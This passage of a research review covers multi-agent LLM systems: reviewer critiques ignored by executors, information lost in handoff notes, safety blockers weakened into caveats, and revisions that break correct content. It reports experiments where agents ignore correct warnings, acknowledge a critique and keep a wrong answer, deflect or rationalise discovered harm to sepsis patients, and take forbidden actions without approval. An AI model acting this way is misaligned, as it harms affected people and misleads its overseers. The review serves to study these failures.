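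The reviewer's proposal was also wrong, though only very slightly. The square of the correct answer is 1 + 2⁻²⁰¹⁹ + 2⁻⁴⁰⁴⁰, which is slightly more than the number under the reviewer's square root. If the executor had adopted the proposal, its answer would still have been wrong, a case of uptake without repair. The proposal also came in the second of two rounds, so the executor apparently had no turn left to use it before submitting.

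If the coupling rate includes many reviews like this, it partly measures the pipeline's schedule. Consistent with that, the pipeline had changed 51.2% of its wrong first answers by the end of internal review and the group had changed 73.8%, which is still a clear difference but much smaller than the one between 33.6% and 93.5%.

More rounds of review helped somewhat. Giving the pipeline a larger budget for internal review raised its average from 1.17 to 2.06 rounds per problem and its final accuracy from 85.2% to 86.3%. The harm from false alarms also rose, from 8.3% to 18.3%, though the two figures were counted slightly differently, and the system still scored below the group.

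Much of the group's lead probably arose before any review. Across all the attempts the researchers could label, internal review raised the share of right answers by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group, after subtracting the right answers it made wrong. That 0.9-point difference can hardly account for the group's 5.8-point lead at the first submission. The comparison is rough because the gains from review include retries as well as first attempts, but it suggests that the group often started with a better answer.

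### Two attempts to increase uptake

A stronger test of the role of uptake is to change only how the critique reaches the executor. Yang and colleagues tried this in two ways on all 4,181 problems.

In the first version, the executor had to begin its reply with a sentence acknowledging the reviewer's critique. The second version required no acknowledgement and moved the critique from the separate block of advice into the executor's main working context, next to the current answer.

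| Version | Final accuracy | Neglect rate | Coupling rate | Repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pipeline | 85.2% | 48.8% | 33.6% | 5.1% |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5% | 79.2% | 17.5% | 3.2% |
| Critique in working context | 86.3% | 69.8% | 22.7% | 4.4% |

The paper also lists the coupling rates of the two modified versions as 20.0% and 24.7%, which leaves the order the same.

Requiring the executor to acknowledge the critique made all the results worse. The executor could comply by writing one sentence and keeping its answer, and it kept wrong answers far more often than before. The models in Feedback Friction likewise claimed to understand nearly all the feedback on answers they then failed to correct. These results cover only one wording of the instruction. Another wording, such as one requiring the executor to explain what it changed, might work better.

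The second version is more puzzling because final accuracy rose by 1.1 points even though the executor responded to correct warnings less often than in the original pipeline and repaired fewer of the answers those warnings concerned. If better delivery had raised accuracy by making the executor respond to warnings more often, the coupling rate should have gone up.

The measures of uptake were lower with the critique in the working context than in the original pipeline, which is the more natural baseline. Yang and colleagues call the result a partial recovery mainly because this version does better than forced acknowledgement on every measure in the table. But forced acknowledgement had itself damaged the pipeline, so doing better than it is weak evidence that delivering the critique this way helps.

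The two versions seem to have faced different sets of errors. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 50 easy errors with 60% uptake and 50 hard ones with 10%, so its overall uptake is 35%. If a change to the system prevents 40 of the easy errors, uptake on the remaining 60 errors falls to about 18%, even though the system makes fewer errors and responds to each kind exactly as before.

This is at most part of the answer. The first draft for each problem comes before any critique, so a new way of delivering critique cannot improve it. If that draft is wrong and the reviewer flags it, it is already in the count. The change could only prevent errors in later drafts.

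The gain in accuracy may also be partly due to chance. It is about 46 problems, and treating the two runs as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.4 to +2.6 points. Comparing the runs problem by problem would narrow that interval. The 2.7-point loss from forced acknowledgement is too large to dismiss as chance.

The two changes show that how a critique is delivered can affect the outcome, but they do not show that higher uptake raised accuracy. What a critique should say and what gets lost when another agent summarises it are separate problems.

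### The same test with Gemma 3

Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 835 of the problems, using Google's Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open-weight model, in every role except grader. The gap in uptake persisted, but the pipeline now came out ahead.

| Procedure | Final accuracy | Precision | Coupling rate | Repair rate | Model calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with retries | 60.5% | – | – | – | 6.9 |
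| Pipeline | 65.6% | 88.1% | 9.2% | 0.9% | 22.8 |
| Group discussion | 58.7% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% | 130.1 |

The group was much better at repairing answers after a correct warning, but it still solved fewer problems than a single agent with retries. Its first submissions were right 38.3% of the time, compared with 42.6% for an agent that made one attempt without discussion. Discussion among weaker models may have changed right answers to wrong ones or led the group to settle on poor answers too early, but the reported figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

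Correct warnings from the pipeline's reviewer led to a repair less than 1% of the time, yet the pipeline beat the single agent by five points. Most of that advantage must have come from something other than the use of critique, perhaps the planning stage or the larger number of model calls. A developer who saw only the final scores and the reviewer's precision could easily have credited the reviewer with the gain.

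### Who has to act on a finding?

In the pipeline, the agent that found an error had to rely on another agent to correct it, and that agent was not required to do so. Many kinds of multi-agent systems divide the work this way.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of these systems. One category, "ignored other agent's input", covers cases where an agent does not properly take into account information or a recommendation it received from another agent. The paper reports a prevalence of 1.90% for this category across 1,642 recorded runs, which a language model labelled using categories developed with human annotators.

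This can be true even though one pipeline kept its answer after two thirds of correct warnings, because the two studies counted different cases. Cemri and colleagues surveyed failures of every kind, including those in runs where no agent had given useful advice. Yang and colleagues counted only cases in which a reviewer had correctly asked for a revision. Ignored critiques can be a small share of all failures even when a particular system ignores most of the correct critiques it receives.

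Later classifications include the same problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists ignored corrections among the causes of failure, along with premature consensus. It examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it does not show how often agents ignore corrections in general. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each hold private information, and links this problem to "delegation without integration".

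Cemri and colleagues also tried giving review more authority in ChatDev, a system whose agents play roles in a software company, from programmer to chief technology officer. They changed it so that a run could end only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the work satisfied all the reviews. On a set of programming tasks, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The change also let the agents work for longer, so some of the gain may have come from the additional rounds.

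### Naming a responsible agent

People in a group are sometimes less likely to deal with a problem than a person alone, because each can leave it to the others. Social psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of AI agents. Their experiments recorded whether an agent that discovered a harmful defect tried to fix it, but did not follow individual critiques from reviewer to reviser.

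One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught.

In an ordinary team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, and eight programmers each wrote one. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's safety score was about 59 points lower than a single agent's running the same model. The gap was about 35 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 1 point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

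Adding review did not reliably help, even when programmers could not finish a part of the work without a reviewer's approval. The researchers tried this with separate reviewers, with programmers reviewing one another, and with the manager reviewing. The gap remained after they told the reviewers to test the behaviour of the whole system and to request changes for any safety problem.

To see what was going wrong, Srinivasan and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label whether any agent in the transcripts had tested the complete program on real data, discovered harm to patients and tried to fix it. Other labels recorded whether an agent *deflected* the problem by saying that someone else should fix it, *rationalised* it by arguing that it needed no fixing, or *ignored* it and signed off without comment. Every label except "ignored" required a verbatim quotation from the transcript. With Mythos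 Preview, the ordinary team tested the program less often than the single agent, discovered harm less often, and was less likely to try to fix the harm it did discover.

The researchers then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every programmer to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap. Requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do, did not close it either. This may be partly because the manager could read the files but not edit them.

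Appointing one programmer as *safety lead* worked much better on the sepsis task. The lead was responsible for the finished system and could modify any file, including the other programmers'. The most reliable arrangement had both a lead and a document of safety requirements that the manager wrote before the work began.

The table averages results over five Claude models. It also includes a second task, in which a news recommender had to balance getting views against avoiding misinformation. The safety score for this task was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

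| Arrangement | Sepsis: gain over the ordinary team | Share of the sepsis gain linked to testing, discovery and fixing | Recommender: gain over the ordinary team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% | 12.4 points |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points | 74% | 4.3 points |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% | 1.5 points |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 6% | 5.3 points |
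| Team with lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% | 8.5 points |

The third column comes from a statistical comparison of about 1,050 runs. The researchers estimated each arrangement's gain, then estimated it again after adjusting for whether an agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. The adjustment removed most of the safety lead's gain, which is what we would expect if the lead worked by getting agents to find and fix problems. The document's gain hardly changed, so the document probably made the programmers more cautious from the start.

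Attempting a fix was associated with a safety score 35.8 points higher, other things being equal. When testing and fixing did not differ, discovery was associated with a score 17.6 points lower, probably because a worse program does more visible harm. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the agents' behaviour, so the evidence that the arrangements caused the gains is stronger than the evidence that testing and fixing explain them.

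Results on the recommender task give much weaker support for naming a responsible agent. Naming a lead, with no other change, added 1.5 points, indistinguishable from zero, and none of the gains was statistically significantly linked to testing, discovery and fixing. Agents in the ordinary team discovered harm in only about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, which may be why giving one agent the authority to fix problems helped so little.

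A third task, writing consulting proposals, gave a more encouraging result. With Claude Opus 4.1, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher for ethical conduct than a single agent, and adding a safety document raised the score further. The differences between single agents and teams were smaller for most other models, and the study tested only Claude models.

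## What is lost when a critique passes from one agent to another?

In many systems, the reviser never sees the reviewer's exact words. A manager agent may read the review and turn it into a plan. On a long task, the system may replace the earlier conversation with a summary because the full text no longer fits into the prompt. Yang and colleagues found that a critique may change nothing even when it arrives intact, but in these systems a finding can also disappear or weaken before the reviser can respond to it.

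The experiments on handoffs mostly used notes on unfinished work, limits on what an agent may do, or permissions to share information, rather than reviews of drafts. A critique contains similar material, so these experiments are a reasonable guide to what a summary tends to drop and which wording still affects the next agent. We can't use them to estimate what share of the findings in a real review goes missing.

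### How much a chain of short notes loses

Researchers can measure what a note leaves out only if they know what it should have contained, which is rarely possible with real work. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem by using 56 small text games whose rules are hidden from the player. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and the other completes it, and the game ends if the player takes too long. The player must work out these rules from what happens on the screen, and scores between 0 and 5.

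The rules of every game fit into 300 characters. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest of the six models, reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts with a statement of the rules that short and in 0.6% without one. A low score therefore reflects not knowing the rules much more than playing badly.

Liu compared a single agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain left the next one a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so the next agent could use general rules but not a list of winning moves.

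All six models learned less in the chain. Their average scores over the last four attempts were 0.26 to 0.67 points lower than the single agent's, or 19% to 48% of what the single agent had gained from experience. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt. For the other two, the eighth agent's performance was closer to the single agent's third attempt.

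Two more versions of the chain show where the loss came from. The table gives the scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the two strongest models, on the ten games where its chain had lost the most.

| What each new agent received | What the writer of the note could read | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 300-character note | Previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| 300-character note | Full record of all attempts so far | 3.47 |
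| Full record of all earlier attempts | No note | 4.29 |
| One agent plays all eight attempts | No note | 4.24 |

Neighbouring rows differ in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts:

total loss = change of agent + one compression + repeated compression

2.59 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

A new agent given the full record did about as well as the agent that had played all the earlier attempts. Shortening the record to 300 characters once lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82, or 70% of the total loss.

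Repeated compression accounted for 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The 82% is a little misleading because Astra's newcomers did better with the full record than the original agent had, which shrinks the total loss and inflates every share of it. Repeated compression caused about 60% of Astra's loss from compression alone.

Liu also chose these games because the chain had done badly on them. Some of the poor results may have been bad luck, in which case any new set of runs would tend to look better. The result for GPT-6.1 Sol avoids this problem because it covers all 56 games. In that test, access to the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, or about 61%.

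### Why the notes fell short

Liu attributes the loss to notes containing what their writers have already concluded. If a rule takes several attempts to work out, no agent in the chain sees enough to state it, and the agents leave out the observations that would have revealed it because they don't yet know that those observations matter. The results fit this explanation well. GPT-6.1 Sol's chain lost only 0.03 points on games that a single agent solved within two attempts, but 1.01 points on games that the single agent needed more than four attempts to solve or never solved.

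Liu also had another model check the notes fact by fact. When one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. When a rule was missing, the next note supplied it only 14% of the time. Wrong statements were rare, but the next note repeated 60% of them and corrected 16%. A reviewer's false alarm could presumably persist through a chain of summaries in the same way.

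Changing the writer's instructions made little difference. Liu tried asking the writer to revise the inherited note, or to write a structured ledger of what the agent had confirmed, ruled out and left open. At 300 characters, the ledger scored 1.57 and an ordinary note scored 1.65. Allowing more space helped. An ordinary note of 1,500 characters scored 3.83, slightly better than a 300-character note by a writer with the full record, but extending it to 3,000 characters brought no further gain.

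For a review loop, this suggests storing the original reviews and giving them to whoever writes the next summary, so that no summary has to rely on the last one. It also suggests that some findings are easier to pass on than others. "The growth figure on page 1 should be 20%, according to the city's table" is a finished conclusion and should survive a chain of notes fairly well. A reviewer's vague sense over three drafts that the data and the argument do not fit together is much more like a half-learned rule, so it may be harder to pass on. Nobody has tested this difference on reviews, and the games are far smaller than a real report or program.

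### The price of a handoff

Giving the next agent everything has a cost too, because models tend to make more mistakes as the text in front of them grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tried to separate that effect from the information a note leaves out. They measured both as log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability of success:

handoff tax = *G*(note) − *G*(record) + load correction

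*G*(note) is the log-loss of an agent that continues from a note, and *G*(record) is the log-loss of one that continues from the full record. The load correction is the extra log-loss expected from the record's greater length alone. If length had no effect on accuracy, the correction would be zero and the tax would be the difference between *G*(note) and *G*(record).

Their own figures make a convenient example. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b kept the running balance of a ledger, one transaction at a time. After twelve transactions, it did the next five either in the same conversation or in a fresh one that began with a note. It got all the graded steps right 81% of the time from the full record and 90% of the time from the note. The log-losses are −ln 0.81 ≈ 0.2107 and −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.1054, and the load correction was 0.172:

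handoff tax ≈ 0.1054 − 0.2107 + 0.172 ≈ 0.067

A tax of 0.067 multiplies the chance of success by *e*^−0.067, or about 0.94, so the information missing from the note lowered the chance of success by about 6%. The agent still did better with the note because the shorter text prevented more errors than the missing information caused.

That example is Anchan and Sen's cross-check. By their main method, the tax was 0.077 for notes of 137 tokens, 0.036 for 183 and 0.015 for 255. It makes sense that longer notes would lose less, but the 95% interval around the middle figure runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so these notes may have lost nothing. The evidence that handing off helps on long ledgers is stronger. With a new agent every five transactions, the final balance was exactly right on 64% of 20-transaction ledgers, compared with 49% for a single agent. On 100-transaction ledgers, the figures were 10%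 and 0%.

Notes most likely did so well here, and so badly in Liu's games, because the ledger agents knew what their successors would need. They had instructions to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions. Liu's players had to pass on rules they had not yet discovered. A review is closer to the ledger in this respect, since a developer can say in advance that a summary must contain each defect, its location and the requested change.

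### Continuing another model's code

Two studies of handoffs in programming used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. An agent solves each problem by changing the code until a set of tests passes.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted an agent at 181 points across 75 of these tasks and had another agent take over. The second agent always received the partly edited files. In some runs it also received the full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary or a note with fixed fields.

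Successors given the full log, a free summary or a note with fixed fields needed 20% to 59% less work than those given the files alone, measured by the number of actions and responses in a typical run. The effect on the share of tasks solved was smaller. It was largest for Devstral Small 2, which solved 34.3% of tasks from the files alone, 49.2% with the full log and about 44% with either kind of note. Notes with fixed fields did no better than free summaries, and the solved rates for the two were within about one percentage point of each other for all three successor models.

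The interruption most like receiving a critique came after a test had failed and the first agent had made one edit in response. The files alone do not show which test failed or why the code changed, and successors given only the files needed the most steps at this point. Extra context raised the solved rate by up to 12.9 percentage points for Qwen3.6-27B and 19.4 for Devstral, but only 31 tasks reached this stage, so those gains amount to four and six tasks.

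Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues studied handoffs between a cheaper model and a stronger one in *The Handoff Tax* (2026). They use "handoff tax" to mean the loss of quality and the extra cost when one model continues another's work, which differs from Anchan and Sen's use of the term. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each figure below is the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven possible switch points.

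| What the second model received, besides the edited files | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the second model | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Nothing else | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model works alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
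| *Stronger model works alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The last two rows differ between columns because each comparison covers only the tasks that were still unfinished at the switch.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger model, did worse when it took over with Luna's full record, solving 67.5% of tasks compared with 79.7% when it received only the edited files. Luna, the weaker model, did 5.6 points better with Sol's record than without it. In both directions, passing on a summary usually gave results close to those from the full record. Each task ran only once per arrangement, so differences of one or two points mean little.

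Giving Opus the full record of Haiku's work was also expensive, at $1.61 per task. Discarding Haiku's attempt and having Opus start again would have solved more tasks and cost $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's attempt.

The full record may be less useful in coding than in some other tasks, because the problem is fully specified from the start and much of the record consists of wrong turns. On web search questions, where useful evidence builds up in the record, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 96% of its advantage over Luna when it inherited Luna's full record.

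Whether a full record helps seems to depend on how good the earlier work was. KC and Budathoki's successors were small models, about the same size as their predecessors, and they benefited from the full log. For a review loop, I would be wary of assuming that passing on everything is safe. It may make sense to give a strong reviser the complete review and the current draft, but leave out a weaker agent's long record of failed attempts. That would also fit Gumaan's finding that including a failed attempt in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat it. This suggestion is still a guess, because Ganz and colleagues did not vary the review and the work record separately.

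### A finding can stay visible and lose its force

A summary of a critique can mention a problem but understate its importance. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to send a vendor summary to an outside party before a deadline. A reviewer notices that the required security approval is missing. The handoff mentions the approval, but only as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

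Sun and colleagues call such a condition a *blocker* and describe it with four fields. The right-hand column shows each field for the invented cycling report from the start of this reference.

| Field | Vendor summary | Cycling report |
|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Do not send it yet | Do not publish it yet |
| Unresolved prerequisite | Security approval is missing | The growth figure is wrong in two places |
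| Authority | Whoever can grant the approval | Whoever checks the correction |
| Fallback | Request approval | Return the report for revision |

The researchers used invented office tasks of this kind. In all 1,296 runs of the main experiment, a reviewer with the full information had correctly identified the blocker. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor chose an action without seeing the original policy. The researchers counted a blocker as *deactivated* if the handoff dropped it, left out fields that mattered for the action, or turned it into a caveat or something to check later.

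They tested five ways of rewriting the blocker. For those with several versions, the table shows the one that deactivated the most blockers.

| Way of rewriting | What happens to the blocker | Blockers deactivated | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | Successive summaries shorten it | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Ownership deferral | The handoff leaves the approval for someone to settle later | 76.7% | 60.8% |
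| Convergence | Repeated assurances of low risk surround it | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Plan assimilation | It becomes an adjustment to a plan already under way | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Precedent substitution | An earlier, similar case stands in for current approval | 38.3% | 24.2% |

When the handoff carried the blocker forward unchanged, it deactivated none and the executor never chose a forbidden action.

Multihop compression damaged the most handoffs (97.2%), but ownership deferral led to about twice as many forbidden actions. The two probably do different kinds of damage. After multihop compression, the prerequisite was missing or weakened in 73.6% of handoffs, so much of the damage is likely to be ordinary loss of content. After ownership deferral, the handoff can still mention the problem but also include a reason to go ahead.

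These rates come from deliberately difficult conditions. One model wrote all the stages of the "multihop" summaries in a single reply, so there was no real chain of agents. The executor was told to treat the handoff as authoritative and to proceed despite mere caveats, which makes some forbidden actions almost inevitable once a blocker has become a caveat. Results also varied widely between models. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4 mini's runs had 22.7% of blockers deactivated and no forbidden actions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode had 64.8% of blockers deactivated and a forbidden-action rate of 58.3%.

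Keeping the fields during compression helped considerably. A version of multihop compression that preserved the structure deactivated 27.8% of blockers and led to no forbidden actions. This result is more encouraging for structured critique than those from Liu's ledger or KC and Budathoki's fixed fields. A plausible reason is that the blocker was already fully worked out, so the fields only had to preserve it.

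### Which missing field does the most harm?

Sun and colleagues took 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, and put the missing information back. Each handoff went to two executors, so each row covers 128 decisions. *Recognition* means the executor treated the condition as a blocker.

| Fields restored | Recognition | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| All four | 99.2% | 0.0% |
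| All except stop status | 40.6% | 7.0% |
| All except prerequisite | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| All except authority | 92.2% | 0.0% |
| All except fallback | 91.4% | 0.0% |

Leaving out the stop status harmed recognition by far the most. Leaving out any other single field made little difference, partly because the original text sometimes still mentioned it.

A companion test restored one field at a time, using newly written handoffs. With no fields restored, executors chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Restoring only the stop status reduced this to zero. The rate was 10.9% with only the fallback restored, 21.9% with only the authority, and 73.4% with only the prerequisite, which is the actual problem. The fallback's effect is harder to interpret because restoring it also replaced the action that the handoff recommended.

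Stating what was wrong therefore had very little effect unless the handoff also made clear that work had to stop. The equivalent in a review loop would be summarizing a critique as "the reviewer questioned the growth figure" when the reviewer had asked for a correction before publication. A reviser would learn about the defect but could reasonably think that fixing it was optional.

Marking every criticism as a blocker is dangerous. The blockers in this experiment were correct by design, but reviewers raise false alarms, and a false alarm marked as a blocker would be harder for the reviser to reject. A handoff could instead preserve the reviewer's own distinction between required changes and suggestions, and the evidence for each.

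Sun and colleagues also left the damaged handoffs unchanged and told the executor to check for authorisation. A mild version of this instruction cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But 95.3% of the handoffs still had a deactivated blocker, so any later agent working from the same record without such an instruction would face the original problem.

### Facts survive better than the rules attached to them

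The stop status is easy to lose. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, found a similar weakness in summaries of conversations about scheduling, medical administration and other office work. They wrote 36 scenarios that contained both facts the next agent needed, such as times and decisions, and rules about using sensitive information, such as "do not include this in the final report".

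A judge model scored how well each item was preserved, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). The first pair of columns covers summaries in a mixture of formats, and the second pair covers summaries of at most 25 words.

| Model | Facts, ordinary handoff | Rules, ordinary handoff | Facts, 25 words | Rules, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
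| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.56 |

Under the 25-word limit, between 25% and 39% of the rules were lost completely, but none of the facts were. That limit is severe, and GPT-5 mini still scored 0.92 on rules when allowed 40 words. The ordinary handoffs lost little of the rules or the facts.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models discard rules because they read them as background. Relabeling the rules from "context" to "instructions" barely changed the scores, which rose in some cases and fell in others. It is still unclear why models discard the rules.

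The wording of a rule mattered a great deal once it reached the next agent. Researchers gave models sensitive information with rules of different strength and counted how often the information appeared in the output, out of 48 runs each.

| Rule attached to the information | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| Polite request not to disclose it | 6 | 5 | 2 |
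| Statement that it is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Direct order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

These counts cover exact phrases and close variants. A second judge that also looked for paraphrases found more disclosures, but they still dropped sharply from "use discretion" to the polite request. To be effective, a rule had to specify what the agent should avoid, and once it did, a stronger tone added little. If critiques work the same way, "consider tightening the causal claims" may have much less effect than "do not say that the lanes caused the increase".

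The most reliable protection was a separate field that listed who was allowed to see each fact. With correct lists, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1 disclosed nothing in any of their 48 runs, and Qwen3 disclosed the information in four. When the researchers reversed the permissions, disclosures rose to between 35 and 44 out of 48. The agents followed the field whether it was right or wrong. The researchers took the correct lists from their own annotations, but a working system would have to extract them from the conversation and could make mistakes.

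### A precedent from hospitals

Hospitals face a similar problem, because doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a programme called I-PASS in nine children's hospital departments. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver, in which the incoming doctor restates the main points.

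The researchers compared 10,740 admissions from before and after the programme began. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%, and preventable harm to patients fell by 30%. Handoffs took no longer than before. Harm that better communication could not have prevented stayed about the same, so a general improvement in care is a less likely explanation, although the study had no separate control group.

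Several I-PASS elements have counterparts in the agent experiments. The action list resembles the requested change, and the contingency plans resemble the fallback. The receiver's restatement resembles the forced acknowledgement that made Yang and colleagues' pipeline worse, except that the doctor restates the plan in front of the colleague who wrote it, who can correct any mistakes. The programme also included workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so it is unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from the handoff format.

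## Does a revision keep what was already right?

A revision can make exactly the requested change and still damage something that nobody criticised. In long research reports, this seems to be a bigger problem than ignored requests.

In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation called Mr Dre to measure whether a revision keeps what was already right. They tested five *deep research agents*, which search the web at length and write long reports with citations. Two were commercial products, OpenAI's Deep Research (the version based on the small model o4-mini) and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The others were LangChain's Open Deep Research, running mainly on GPT-4.1-mini, and two systems with open models, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu.

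### How Mr Dre scores a revision

The agents answered 266 research questions from three datasets. Experts had written a list of criteria for each question, such as a finding the report should mention or a comparison it should make. The lists averaged between 13 and 26 criteria, depending on the dataset. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave each criterion a score *sᵢ* of 0 if the report did not cover it, 0.5 for partial coverage and 1 for full coverage. With *wᵢ* as the importance of the criterion:

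coverage = Σ *wᵢsᵢ* ÷ Σ *wᵢ*

Two further measures compare the report before and after a revision:

incorporation rate = requested criteria with a full score after the revision ÷ all requested criteria

break rate = criteria whose score fell ÷ criteria that scored above 0 before the revision

A few criteria have negative weights because they describe errors the report should avoid. For these criteria, a break means the revision introduced more of the error.

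Each agent wrote a report and then revised it in response to one of three kinds of feedback. For *content feedback*, the researchers picked a criterion that the report had not fully met, and a model turned it into a request a user might make. For *format feedback*, the model adapted one of 21 stock requests, such as adding a glossary or using bullet points, and a judge decided whether the agent had complied. The third kind tested self-revision by giving the agent only the instruction "Please reflect on your current report and revise it".

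### How a successful edit can lower the score

Suppose the cycling report is judged on 13 equally important criteria. It fully meets 12 but doesn't discuss road safety, and the user asks for a paragraph on that. The agent adds a good paragraph, but while rewriting the report, it also drops two earlier points and makes two others vaguer.

| Criteria | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| Road safety (requested) | 0 | 1 |
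| Eight that stay the same | 8 | 8 |
| Two that disappear | 2 | 0 |
| Two that become partial | 2 | 1 |
| Total out of 13 | 12 (92.3%) | 10 (76.9%) |

The incorporation rate is 100%, the break rate is 4 out of 12 (33%), and coverage falls by 15 points. One successful request can offset only one complete loss or two partial ones. As in Zhang's formula for self-revision, a better draft has more correct content that a revision can break.

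### What the five agents did

The real agents behaved much like the invented one. The last column averages the three datasets equally.

| Agent | Requested content added | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-revision | Change in coverage, content feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% | −5.9 points |
| Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% | −10.1 points |
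| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% | −8.5 points |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% | −5.0 points |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% | +0.3 points |

Break rates averaged 31% after content feedback and 21% after format feedback. The paper's summary gives a range of 16–28%, which appears to be each agent's average over all three kinds of feedback. That range understates the damage from content feedback.

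Many of the breaks were probably partial. On ResearchRubrics, the dataset with the longest lists, OpenAI's agent started at 62% coverage and dropped 6.6 points. If it had completely lost 30% of what it covered, the drop would have been roughly 15 points, even after counting the requested addition. Some of the difference may also come from criteria that the new version happened to meet without being asked.

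The losses after format feedback are harder to excuse, since those requests concerned only presentation. Annotators examined 50 of the requests and found that all could be met without changing the content. In one case, the user asked for more variety in sentence length in an article about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The revised passage had livelier sentences but no longer mentioned the company's product for commercial clients or its plans to expand beyond government work.

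Revision also made citations worse. Chen and colleagues measured *citation faithfulness*, the share of cited claims that their sources support. After content feedback, it fell by 4 to 27 points on every dataset for all four agents that cite sources. After self-revision, Sonar's fell the most, by 56 to 67 points, mainly because 68% of its revised reports contained no citations. Readers could no longer check the claims in those reports, though the claims were not necessarily less true than before.

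These results depend on an automated judge, which might mistake reworded content for lost content. Two of the researchers therefore checked 30 criteria that the judge had marked as met in the first version and broken in the second. They agreed with 95.8% of the 60 judgments, so most of the breaks look real. The paper's significance tests for break rates are less useful because they compare the rates with zero. A break rate can't be negative, so even a little noise can push it above zero. The difference between two independent first drafts on the same question would be a more informative baseline, since those drafts would also differ in what they cover.

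### More rounds and more requests

Chen and colleagues then had the agents write a first draft and three revisions for 75 questions, with one new content request before each revision. They compared each agent with an ideal reviser that met every request and broke nothing. After the third revision, the agents were between 9 points (OpenAI) and 26 points (Sonar) below this ideal. Sonar and Tongyi made little or no overall progress. The other three improved gradually, and their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%.

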